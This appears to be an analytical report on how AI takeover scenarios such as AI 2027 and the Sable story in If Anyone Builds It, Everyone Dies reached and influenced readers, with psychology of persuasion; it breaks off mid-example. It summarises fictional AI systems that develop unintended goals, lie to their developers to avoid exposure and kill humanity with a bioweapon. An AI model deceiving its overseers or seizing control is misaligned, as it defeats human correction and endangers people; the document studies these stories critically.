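# The influence of AI takeover scenarios on policymakers, AI company staff and the public

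## The scenarios in question and what counts as influence

In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper" by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). The guest was the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed earlier that month (Douthat, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). The paper was almost certainly AI 2027, a month-by-month story with one ending in which AI kills everyone. The fact that Vance read it does not prove that it influenced him, since he could have disbelieved it, already held the same views, or believed it without changing anything he did.

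Worry about AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, is much older than this story. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. As Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* (2025), he set out the core of its position mostly in online writing between 2005 and 2008. Much of that writing was abstract argument, which makes a case for AI risk from general premises without describing a specific sequence of events. A detailed scenario is more specific. It is a dated, step-by-step account of how events could unfold, offered as a forecast, a warning or a plan.

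Some terms recur in both kinds of writing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) defines it as the ability to do complex knowledge work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. AGI is supposed to lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough to do AI research, the research produces better systems, and those systems do the next round of research faster. An AI system is misaligned if it has goals that its developers did not intend. Takeover stories depend on misalignment because the AI in them has to pursue something that people would not let it have.

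A timeline is a person's estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive, ideally expressed as probabilities spread over many years. The most likely single year (the mode) can come well before the year by which arrival is as likely as not (the median). *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025), from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, explains why. Suppose that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and a wave of public unrest would each delay AI, and that each has a 30% chance of happening. The most likely story includes none of them, because each probably won't happen. But the chance of avoiding all three, if they are independent, is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. An author who always writes down the most likely next event therefore ends up with a story in which AI arrives sooner than the author expects.

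### The three works

*Situational Awareness* came first, in June 2024. Its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI much smarter than people, until the company fired him that April. He says he had sought outside feedback on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he had a financial stake in the forecast. The series is free online and runs to 165 pages and 50,000 words, Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

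Aschenbrenner (2024) bases the scenario in *Situational Awareness* mainly on extrapolation. He estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year and that better algorithms add as much again, for a combined tenfold gain each year. This excludes any gains from turning chatbots into agents. On this basis he finds AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, while the United States races China and sets up a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner devotes one chapter to loss of control and thinks the technical problem is solvable.

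He names no intended reader. In his announcement he complained, as an investor might, that almost nobody was "pricing in" what was coming, but the programme in the closing essay, *Parting Thoughts*, reads as if he wrote it for national-security officials. He says there that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, that a pause is out of the question, and that the dangers are real but manageable. He thought it important to be concrete and offered the series as the single most likely course of the decade, though he expected to have got important parts wrong. The series is a borderline case of a detailed scenario because it is more an argument with dates attached than a story.

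AI 2027, published on 3 April 2025, is written entirely as a story. Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it engaging. In the AI Futures Project's summary of the plot, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research during 2027. China steals the model, and OpenBrain's AI develops goals that nobody intended. The story splits into two endings after staff find that the AI has lied to them about research that could have exposed it. In the "race" ending, the company and its government partners continue because China is only months behind. They spread the AI through the military and the government, and once the AI has enough robots, it releases a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the US combines its leading AI projects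 and outside researchers help with safety. The result is a superintelligence loyal to a small committee of executives and officials.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say their goal in *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy and that no part of it, including the milder ending, is a recommendation. In a funding appeal (AI Futures Project, 2025), the team listed an "endorsed" ending as something still to write, and the scenario's website now links to a later work, *AI 2040*. Before publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project conceded that any forecast so specific would turn out to be inaccurate.

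Still, the team clearly wanted to influence readers. The appeal addresses two different groups. It opens with the complaint that many people in influential positions barely pay attention to AGI, then turns to the hundreds who work on the subject but make foreseeable mistakes, such as underrating what a company can do with models it uses only internally. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander hoped to make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least to get people to say specifically why they disagreed. He also described the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before the launch, so a reader who came away certain of 2027 was more confident in that date than the team was.

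*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, went on sale on 16 September 2025. It is a commercially published book of about 60,000 words, mostly argument, and according to Penguin's description it calls for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025), Soares said that the book was for a broad audience and that he wanted to bring the conversation into the mainstream and "get the world onto a different track". This is the bluntest statement of purpose behind any of the three works.

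Chapters 7 to 9 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tell one extended extinction story, about a company called Galvanic and its AI, Sable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deliberately chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. *Resources for Part II* says the story "isn't a prediction", and *Why did you pick this setup?* points out that every detail is another chance to be wrong. They included the story because some people find the danger more real once they imagine a particular path to it, but they insist that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They also give no year that could be checked, since, as Soares told the Carnegie Endowment, timing is really hard to call.

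Collier takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but found Yudkowsky and Soares's book incoherent. She objects that its conclusions rest on a sudden leap in AI ability, which they barely defend. Yudkowsky denies that his arguments need one. The objection bears on influence because two readers could both come away worried about AI but want incompatible laws. Collier argues that different takeover stories lead to different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want to forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring. Collier understands the view behind AI 2027 to be that several competing AIs grow more capable over a period of years. In that case, people would get repeated chances to catch them misbehaving, and such a drastic rule would be harder to justify.

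### Levels of influence

Exposure means that a work, or some account of it, reached somebody. Page loads, video views and press coverage are decent evidence of that. Sales ranks are harder to interpret, because a high rank can reflect how well a book's authors mobilised existing supporters as much as how many other people came across it. Soares, for example, asked supporters to order his book early because early orders count towards first-week sales, which determine its place on best-seller lists. One commenter had already ordered a copy as a cheap way to improve humanity's odds.

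To show that someone has read a scenario, one needs something that only the text could have supplied, such as a reply to a specific passage or discussion in a reading group of the kind that MIRI offered to support in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025). A person's own word, like Vance's, is some evidence, though people do overstate what they have read. The AI Futures Project reported almost one million visitors in the first weeks, but a visit can last ten seconds, so the figure doesn't show reading. Knowing the plot doesn't show it either, because the video series AI in Context retold the Sable story in a 40-minute film that also covered the book's arguments. The film-makers' list of differences from the book says that they simplified or cut complications like the large suite of mathematics problems that Galvanic sets Sable and the several waves of the later pandemic,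 so someone who mentions the waves has probably read the book.

Belief change is harder to show, because one has to know what the reader thought beforehand. The best evidence would be a probability or date that people gave before and after reading, compared with the answers of similar people who read something else. Praise is weaker evidence, because it can come from readers who already agreed. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms called the scenario really impressive and reported telling lots of people to read it, but Harms works at MIRI and already expected superintelligence to end badly. On its *About Us* page, the AI 2027 team offered at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind about an important forecast so much that it would have written the scenario substantially differently. Claims that AI 2027 changed a reader's mind should be about as specific.

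A change of priorities shows in how people allocate limited time and money, such as in a minister's agenda, a laboratory's research budget or a committee's schedule of hearings. Members of the AI 2027 team gave talks at OpenAI, Harvard and the Federation of American Scientists soon after publication. Such an invitation shows curiosity and takes about an hour of the host's time. It would be evidence of changed priorities if staff then moved to different projects and left some record of why.

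Action is a decision with effects beyond the reader's own thinking, such as a bill, a resignation or a delayed product, and the evidence has to rule out that the person would have done the same thing anyway. The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise, a role-play of about four hours in which 8 to 14 players take parts such as the US president or the head of an AI company. Two people told the project that the exercise had caused them to shift career path. Their testimony is fairly direct, but it is not enough to show that the scenario influenced them, because they are anonymous, the project reported their words in a fundraising appeal, and they credited the exercise and not the published story.

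People don't have to pass through these levels in order. An official can act on an aide's two-page summary without reading the original. A student can read all of it and change their mind completely, but have no budget to reallocate.

### Three effects on a reader

A story can influence people by persuading a doubter, making an existing worry vivid, or giving people who already agree a common set of names and events to refer to. These effects are easy to confuse because all of them produce enthusiastic readers.

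A commenter under Soares's announcement is an example of someone who could be persuaded. The commenter had not followed AI closely since GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, and could not understand a friend's terror of AI, but asked to read the book that same day. If the commenter finished the book and came to share the friend's fear, that would be persuasion, but the thread contains no follow-up.

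Aschenbrenner describes vividness well from his own experience. A few years before 2024, he took the idea of AGI seriously, but it was still abstract, confined to models and probability estimates. By 2024 it felt "visceral". He attributes the change to seeing how and where AGI would be built, not to a story. The case of the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda comes closer to showing that a story can have the same effect. Nanda, whom the AI 2027 team thanks for reviewing its text, called the scenario scarily plausible when he made a small donation, although it ran substantially faster than his own predictions. He wrote that it had made his thinking more concrete and more alert to particular questions, such as whether an AI would try to align its successor. Nothing in the comment suggests that his timeline changed.

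Shared vocabulary has more modest effects. Another donor, Chris Prichard, valued AI 2027 as something to share with friends, family and colleagues because it made it much easier to be concrete with them. The effect can be sharper among specialists. Wei Dai and Kokotajlo already believed AI was dangerous, but the story gave them a specific event to disagree about. Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, asked why Agent-4, the misaligned model in the story, does nothing when OpenBrain's staff catch it, since it would surely know. Kokotajlo answered that it might be brilliant at AI research and much weaker at office politics, or that the staff might act before it noticed.

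Persuasion should change the probabilities and dates that people state. Vividness can change what people attend to and how urgently they act without changing those estimates, and a shared vocabulary might have no measurable effect except that people start using terms like "OpenBrain" in conversation. For public opinion, persuasion may be roughly the only one of these that matters. But Aschenbrenner estimated that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming. If a group that small makes the decisions, and most of its members already accept the danger, then a shared picture of what might go wrong could matter more than persuading many people elsewhere.

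## How many people the scenarios reached and how the press covered them

The AI 2027 website had about one million unique visitors within a few weeks of its launch in April 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's funding appeal. Visitor counters usually count browsers, so someone who opened the page on a phone and a computer may appear twice. The project doesn't seem to have published a later total. When the 80,000 Hours podcast later interviewed Kokotajlo, the host cited the figure for the first weeks and said it must be much higher by then.

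There is also no public figure for how many visitors reached either ending, though publicity for the scenario has sometimes described the million visitors as a million readers. The project's blog is a somewhat better sign of interest that outlasted one visit. It had 5,000 subscribers when the team wrote its appeal, or about one for every 200 visitors. The number of readers is surely higher, since many people read something closely without subscribing, but the published figures are consistent with either 50,000 or 500,000.

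Kokotajlo and Alexander gave a launch interview to Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has a large following among people who work in AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that 166,000 people had watched the interview by the time the website neared a million visitors. Some viewers must also have visited the website, so adding the two figures would overstate the audience.

### The video adaptations

Far more people came across the story on YouTube. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI risk, released *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a film of just over half an hour, on the AI in Context channel. 80,000 Hours told its newsletter's roughly 500,000 subscribers in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that it was time for the broader public to join the conversation.

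The film-makers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. A commenter under *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* reported 178,000 on the third day. By December the film had 8.9 million views (Messinger, 2025, *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*). The latest public figure seems to be from March 2026, when *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reported that the film had recently passed 10 million.

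The film's view count is higher than the number of people who watched it, and higher still than the number who finished it. By December, people had watched for 1.4 million hours, or about nine and a half minutes per view, which is 29% of the film. Such averages usually combine many people who leave in the first minute with fewer who stay to the end. The film follows the plot roughly in order, so a typical viewer may well have left before the point where the AI kills people.

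Most of this audience came from outside the AI safety world. About 96% of the traffic came from within YouTube, and Messinger notes that people became more likely to click on the film after the first wave from the newsletter had passed. That suggests YouTube's recommendations reached strangers who were keener on it than the subscribers had been. About 197,000 people subscribed to the channel after watching. Viewers who disliked the film called it alarmist or too speculative, and some guessed that its presenter, Aric Floyd, was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect.

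Messinger thinks the story helped, because a story compels people to keep watching, but also credits the film's cinematic look, its opening, and constant testing of titles and thumbnails. The channel's second film, about the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, had only 2.7 million views but held people for longer, with an average of 35%. The two films are hard to compare, though, because one that YouTube shows to millions of strangers will lose more of them early on. The success of other people's versions is better evidence that the subject itself attracts viewers. A BBC World Service film about AI 2027 was unusually successful by the BBC's standards, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan got 8.1 times her average. However, these are the adaptations that people noticed, and nobody has counted the ones that flopped.

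Messinger estimates that an hour of viewing is worth between one three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, because viewers are more passive and less likely to be the people the charity wants to reach. On that scale, 1.4 million hours of video equal between about 4,700 and 467,000 hours of reading. The range is wide because, as Messinger says, the team has no good data on who watches or whether watching changes what they do. When a commenter from an animal charity asked what outcome the programme was evaluating for, Messinger replied that the team had not yet found an end metric and called this its biggest open question.

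### From blogs to general news

Written coverage started among specialists. Alexander introduced the scenario on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and other bloggers almost immediately challenged its assumptions and methods. Steve Newman called it a bet against Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can be sped up. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without AI's help, but their scenario fit that work into roughly a year. Newman expected that at least one part of the research could not be sped up that much. Another critic, Peter Johnson, found that one of the team's forecasting models assumed such strong acceleration that it would predict AGI within a few years even from an extremely low starting level of capability. The team admitted that they had built this part quickly and roughly,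 but they defended the trend behind it and said they had relied more on a second model.

Readers of these blogs saw serious objections along with the scenario. They were also a small, like-minded group. At an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour" in a San Francisco bar, someone played a clip of a cartoon girl dancing in front of the scenario's charts.

The scenario reached wider audiences while specialists were still discussing it. In the same few weeks, Kokotajlo appeared on *Hard Fork*, the *New York Times* technology podcast, and on the show of Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster whose audience overlaps little with Alexander's. He and Lifland also appeared on the podcast of Lawfare, which has a following among national security lawyers and officials. The statistician Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova, both serious poker players, discussed on their own podcast whether an AI could manipulate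 people. Silver thought people can often tell when they are being manipulated, as good poker players do. Konnikova answered that poker players already know their opponents are out to beat them, whereas people in ordinary life have to stay open to real allies.

None of these programmes seems to have published audience figures for these episodes, so we can say what kinds of people they added to the audience but not how many. The interview with the most visible consequence was probably Douthat's in May 2025, because Vance mentioned its guest's paper in the same month. Douthat is a conservative who writes a column on politics and religion. He opened the episode of Interesting Times by telling listeners that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us", which would bring either a strange utopia or a threat to kill everyone. Audience size alone would be a poor way to rank these appearances,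 because it counts a vice president the same as any other listener.

By 2026, journalists who disliked the whole genre were using AI 2027 as a reference point. *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* (Pearl, 2026) lists it first among the stories that AI people had let "seep into their brains", followed by Citrini Research's story about white-collar unemployment in 2028, which moved share prices, and *Europe 2031*, by eight researchers, think-tank staff and investors. Pearl, who has published a book of hypothetical scenarios himself, thinks the influence of these documents is bad for the world. Specialists still treated the scenario as worth debating. In July 2026 the AI 2027 team released *AI 2040*, its proposal for how the US and China could slow down together, and Lawfare invited Kokotajlo back to discuss it.

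### The book and the documentary

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* almost certainly reached fewer people than the videos did, though it cost $30 and took several hours to read. It ranked seventh on the *New York Times* list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Wikipedia gives the date of the list as 5 October 2025. Neither MIRI nor the publisher seems to have released sales figures or said how many weeks the book stayed on the list. Under the LessWrong post, one commenter pointed out that the book had few Amazon reviews and asked what a place on the list implied. Another replied that bookshops give the list some weight when they decide what to stock. If so, a high rank also helps a book reach more readers later.

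Soares's request for early orders was part of a larger campaign. A MIRI employee who did not work on the book separately encouraged pre-orders in *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Alexander passed on the book team's pre-order notice to readers of Astral Codex Ten. On release day, MIRI suggested that supporters buy a few copies as Christmas gifts, three months early, and review the book on Amazon. Such campaigns are common and not improper, but nobody seems to have said how much of the book's rank this one accounts for.

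In December 2025 MIRI called the launch a success, but it had an obvious reason to be upbeat: it was trying to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser for six years, with the book as its main achievement of the year. Foreign publishers have also paid for translations, which is a sign of reach that does not depend on MIRI's supporters. *MIRI Newsletter 125* lists Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions and gives dates in spring 2026 for Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese ones. On the first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, offered another 1,000 copies as free e-books.

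*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was also endorsed by people outside the usual circle, including several former security officials. Jon Wolfsthal, who oversaw arms control on the US National Security Council, gave the strongest endorsement. Messinger and Floyd quote him as calling the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Fiona Hill, another former senior director at the council, called the book serious and its analysis chilling. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, was more careful. On the book's website, she says it raises a serious issue that demands attention, and a person could agree with that while rejecting the claim in the title. In *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a supporter admitted to having expected far fewer people to endorse a book with such a blunt title.

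Endorsements like these are better evidence of exposure than a sales rank is, since an endorser has usually at least looked at the book. They are little evidence of how the public received it, because MIRI and the publisher gathered many of them before it went on sale and printed the favourable ones. The security officials who endorsed it were all former officials, so they could do so without committing a government to anything.

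Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. Stephen Marche's review in the *New York Times* was hostile, while the *Guardian* and the *New Yorker* both put the book on their lists of the best of 2025, which the publisher advertised. The *Times* also publicized the book through its reporter Kevin Roose, who profiled Yudkowsky and interviewed him on *Hard Fork*, and the book appeared on the paper's bestseller list. Marche's review added to the book's exposure too. It may also have made readers less likely to believe the book, but nobody seems to have measured that.

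The *Atlantic* printed a long excerpt from chapter 2, which is part of the book's argument, not the story of Sable. Soares appeared on *War Room*, the podcast of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. AARP, the American organisation for older people, listed the book in its autumn preview. The channel AI in Context released its film of the book in March 2026, which added interviews with a sitting congressman and a former Trump adviser on AI. In a comment on the announcement, Jacob Peacock praised the film but suspected that it was too technical for a general audience, and asked whether anyone had tested it on one.

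In the same month, Daniel Roher's documentary on related themes, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, opened in American cinemas. It follows a father-to-be who asks what sort of world his child will grow up in. Apple TV's page for *The AI Doc* (2026) lists Yudkowsky and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the cast. The film consists of interviews rather than a detailed scenario. Of 57 reviews, 49 were favourable, but not many people bought tickets. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026) records US takings of $1.27 million over two weeks in 786 cinemas, with a 61% fall in the second weekend. At about $12 a ticket, that is roughly 100,000 admissions, or 1% of the views of the 80,000 Hours film. The documentary came out for home viewing 18 days after its cinema premiere. Its home audience may be much larger, but there seem to be no public figures for it.

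A free video that cost about $160,000, including staff time, had by far the widest reach. A documentary with a studio, a wide release and three of the most powerful people in AI sold fewer tickets than the video got views in three days. The documentary didn't necessarily have less influence, because someone who saw all 104 minutes in a cinema watched for about eleven times as long as the average YouTube viewer.

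### A year in the title

The title of AI 2027 gave journalists a short way to describe it. Kokotajlo has since said that he and his co-authors chose it by a survey among themselves. His first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast he wrote in 2021 that had held up well. "Crunchtime 2027" came second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. With hindsight, he thinks only the third would have been better than "AI 2027", though its proposed web address also included 2027.

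Yudkowsky later complained that the title gained attention in the short term at the expense of credibility once 2027 arrived. Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have picked another name if he had objected before the launch. Another participant in the discussion thought the choice hardly mattered, because nobody would hold the title against the authors if AI looked extraordinary by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" would not have helped them if it didn't. That is a reasonable view of how people will eventually judge the scenario, but until then every change in the authors' forecasts looks like a retreat from the year in the title.

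The authors said at the time that they were uncertain, and Alexander's launch post was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But Kokotajlo and colleagues added an explanation to the opening of the scenario itself only on 22 November 2025, after its first million visitors. The new paragraph explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Several summaries of AI 2027 also left out its milder ending, so people who read only those summaries would not know it exists. Pearl describes the scenario as a story in which a superintelligent AI kills humanity. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, describes it as the one in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills us all. eWeek gives much the same plot in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. Douthat, who had spent about an hour with Kokotajlo, mentioned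 both endings.

Press coverage in January 2026 combined these simplifications. On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project had released a new forecasting model that gave later dates than before. The *Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal exactly how long was left. TechCentral.ie, in *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), said Kokotajlo had pushed a doomer scenario back to 2030. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had dismissed AI 2027 as fiction from the start, wrote that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled.

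On 27 January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, described what they thought newspapers had got wrong. Some articles implied that the team had been confident of 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with a new median, which makes any delay look longer than it is. Some also attributed the default dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, though they came from Lifland's more cautious assumptions.

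The forecasts they list show how large the second error is. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when AI 2027 came out and December 2030 in January 2026, a slip of about two and a half years. Lifland's went from 2031 to the start of 2035, a slip of about three and a half. Somebody who compared the 2027 in the title with Lifland's new date would find a slip of more than seven years, about twice the actual change in his forecast.

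The newspapers were right, though, that both men expected AGI later than they had nine months before. Some coverage also included the caveats. The Irish Examiner ran *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, nearly the same headline as the *Guardian*'s, but reported that the team had called 2027 a "most likely" guess and that some members expected a longer timeline. It also quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, who said that many other people had been moving their dates back because AI's abilities were so uneven. The team accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. After the articles appeared, it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first.

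The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, and the book gives no year, so newspapers had no predicted date to report as postponed.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote to the contact address of each publication. One replied, denying that its article contained a mistake. The team's correction drew 65 likes on the AI Futures Project's blog, compared with 188 for the model that had prompted the coverage. Both numbers are far below the readership of a national newspaper. When the team next revised its dates, in April 2026, it subtitled the post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

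## How a detailed story changes what a reader believes

Page views and headlines can't show whether a story about AI takeover changed anyone's mind. Psychologists have studied for decades how stories and vivid details affect belief, though mostly with students, short texts and topics far from AI. Their experiments give some reason to expect that AI 2027 or the Sable chapters would persuade readers, and to worry that the stories would persuade them too much.

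### Absorption and counter-arguing

Psychologists use the term "narrative transportation" for a reader's absorption in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) measured it with 15 statements, such as that the reader could easily picture the events or that their mind wandered. Readers rate each statement from 1 to 7, so total scores run from 15 to 105.

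In three of Green and Brock's four experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a small girl to death in a shopping centre. The students then answered questions about beliefs that the story implies but never states, such as how common stabbings are and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised. The half of the students who were more absorbed in the story gave answers closer to its implications, but the gaps were often small. Among the 97 students in the first experiment, support for restricting patients averaged 96 out of 120 in the more absorbed half and 87 in the other half, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When Green and Brock combined the three experiments, the gaps were reliable for all four sets of beliefs they measured.

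The second experiment also tested for resistance to the story by having 69 students go back over it and circle its "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 on average and the less absorbed about 10.5. Students who enjoy hard thinking circled no more than other students. The results suggest that absorbed readers argue less with what they read, but don't prove it, because repeatedly noticing mistakes also makes it hard to become absorbed.

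The fourth experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. Students read "Two Were Left", a three-page story about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe, neither of whom will kill the other. Some read it normally. Others searched it for words too hard for a fourth grader, which lowered their absorption to about 59 points, compared with about 64 for normal readers. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's message about loyalty, normal readers averaged 4.86, those who searched for words 4.65, and people who had not read the story 4.50. The gap between normal readers and people who had not read the story is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is large for a three-page text. Some of the gap between the two groups of readers may be due to comprehension, since those who searched for words remembered slightly less of the plot.

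Whether Green and Brock presented the story as fact or fiction made almost no difference in any of the experiments. In one, they told some students that the murder came from a doctor's dream, and those students were as absorbed as the rest. If the same is true of AI stories, Yudkowsky and Soares's statement that the Sable story isn't a prediction may do little to reduce its effect on readers.

### Imagining an event

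Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a well-told story. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who had imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance of winning than those who had imagined a Ford victory did. The students knew the scene was hypothetical, as Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic*.

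Carroll ran a second experiment, with 93 students and a college football team. Students who had imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. The effect is therefore less dependable than the election experiment alone would suggest. In both experiments, some students also had to explain how the imagined result came about, but this did not strengthen the effect.

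In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter extended the finding to events in people's own lives. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes the results. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when they had the chance. The cable experiment is unusual because it measured behavior as well as belief, though subscribing to cable is a much smaller commitment than changing careers or voting on a bill.

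The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If this is right, trying to imagine an event that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely, and Sherman and colleagues found that it can. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a related experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, who asked people to recall either six or twelve times when they had been assertive. Those who recalled six rated themselves as more assertive than those who recalled twelve, apparently because twelve were hard to recall.

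The most important difference between a scenario and an abstract argument about AI takeover may be that the scenario describes how the takeover happens. The abstract argument is often that a superintelligence would find some way to defeat us, which leaves the reader to imagine how. A reader who tries and fails may conclude that there is no way. AI 2027 and the Sable chapters describe one in detail, so they can make takeover seem more likely even to someone who learns no new facts about AI from them.

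People also give more weight to a small probability that they already accept when they can easily imagine examples of the event. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors considered a defendant who claimed that a DNA match was a coincidence. They took the claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match too.

### The conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which B happens, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B), whether or not A and B are related.

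Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The description sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so the students seem to have judged how well each answer fitted Linda instead of how probable it was. Tversky and Kahneman asked another group which answer they would rather bet on for a $10 prize, and 56% still chose the feminist bank teller, even though that bet can win only if the other one would win too.

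Some psychologists, notably Ralph Hertwig, have argued that the conjunction fallacy is mostly a misunderstanding, because people don't use words like "and" and "probability" the way experimenters do. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) tested that argument on 1,032 people by repeating an experiment that Hertwig and Kahneman had worked on together. It found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James, and it found no support for the idea that ambiguous wording causes the effect. The fallacy is real but depends on the material, so we shouldn't assume that every added detail makes a forecast more convincing.

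Tversky and Kahneman ran the experiment closest to AI scenarios at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, using geometric means to limit the effect of a few very high answers. Participants thus rated the more detailed forecast more than three times as probable as the simpler one, although two events together cannot be more probable than one of them alone.

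No forecaster saw both versions, so none knowingly ranked the two events in the wrong order. The second group may have reasoned well if the mention of Poland reminded them of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked. In that case, the mistake was the first group's low figure. Another pair of questions fits this reading. The forecasters gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices, which is a smaller gap than in the diplomatic question. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a big fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning them adds less.

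The same uncertainty applies to anyone who thinks takeover is more likely after reading AI 2027. The details may have misled them, or they may have learned of a route to takeover that they had wrongly ignored, and their new estimate would be the same in both cases.

Details that seem to cause the outcome are especially misleading. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. 58% wrongly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the person over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr G., only 29% made this mistake. Takeover scenarios consist largely of causal details, because the author wants each event to give a reason for the next.

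A worked example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that a scenario has five steps:

1. A company automates its own AI research.
2. The research produces a superintelligence.
3. The superintelligence has goals that nobody intended.
4. The company uses it widely anyway.
5. It takes control for good.

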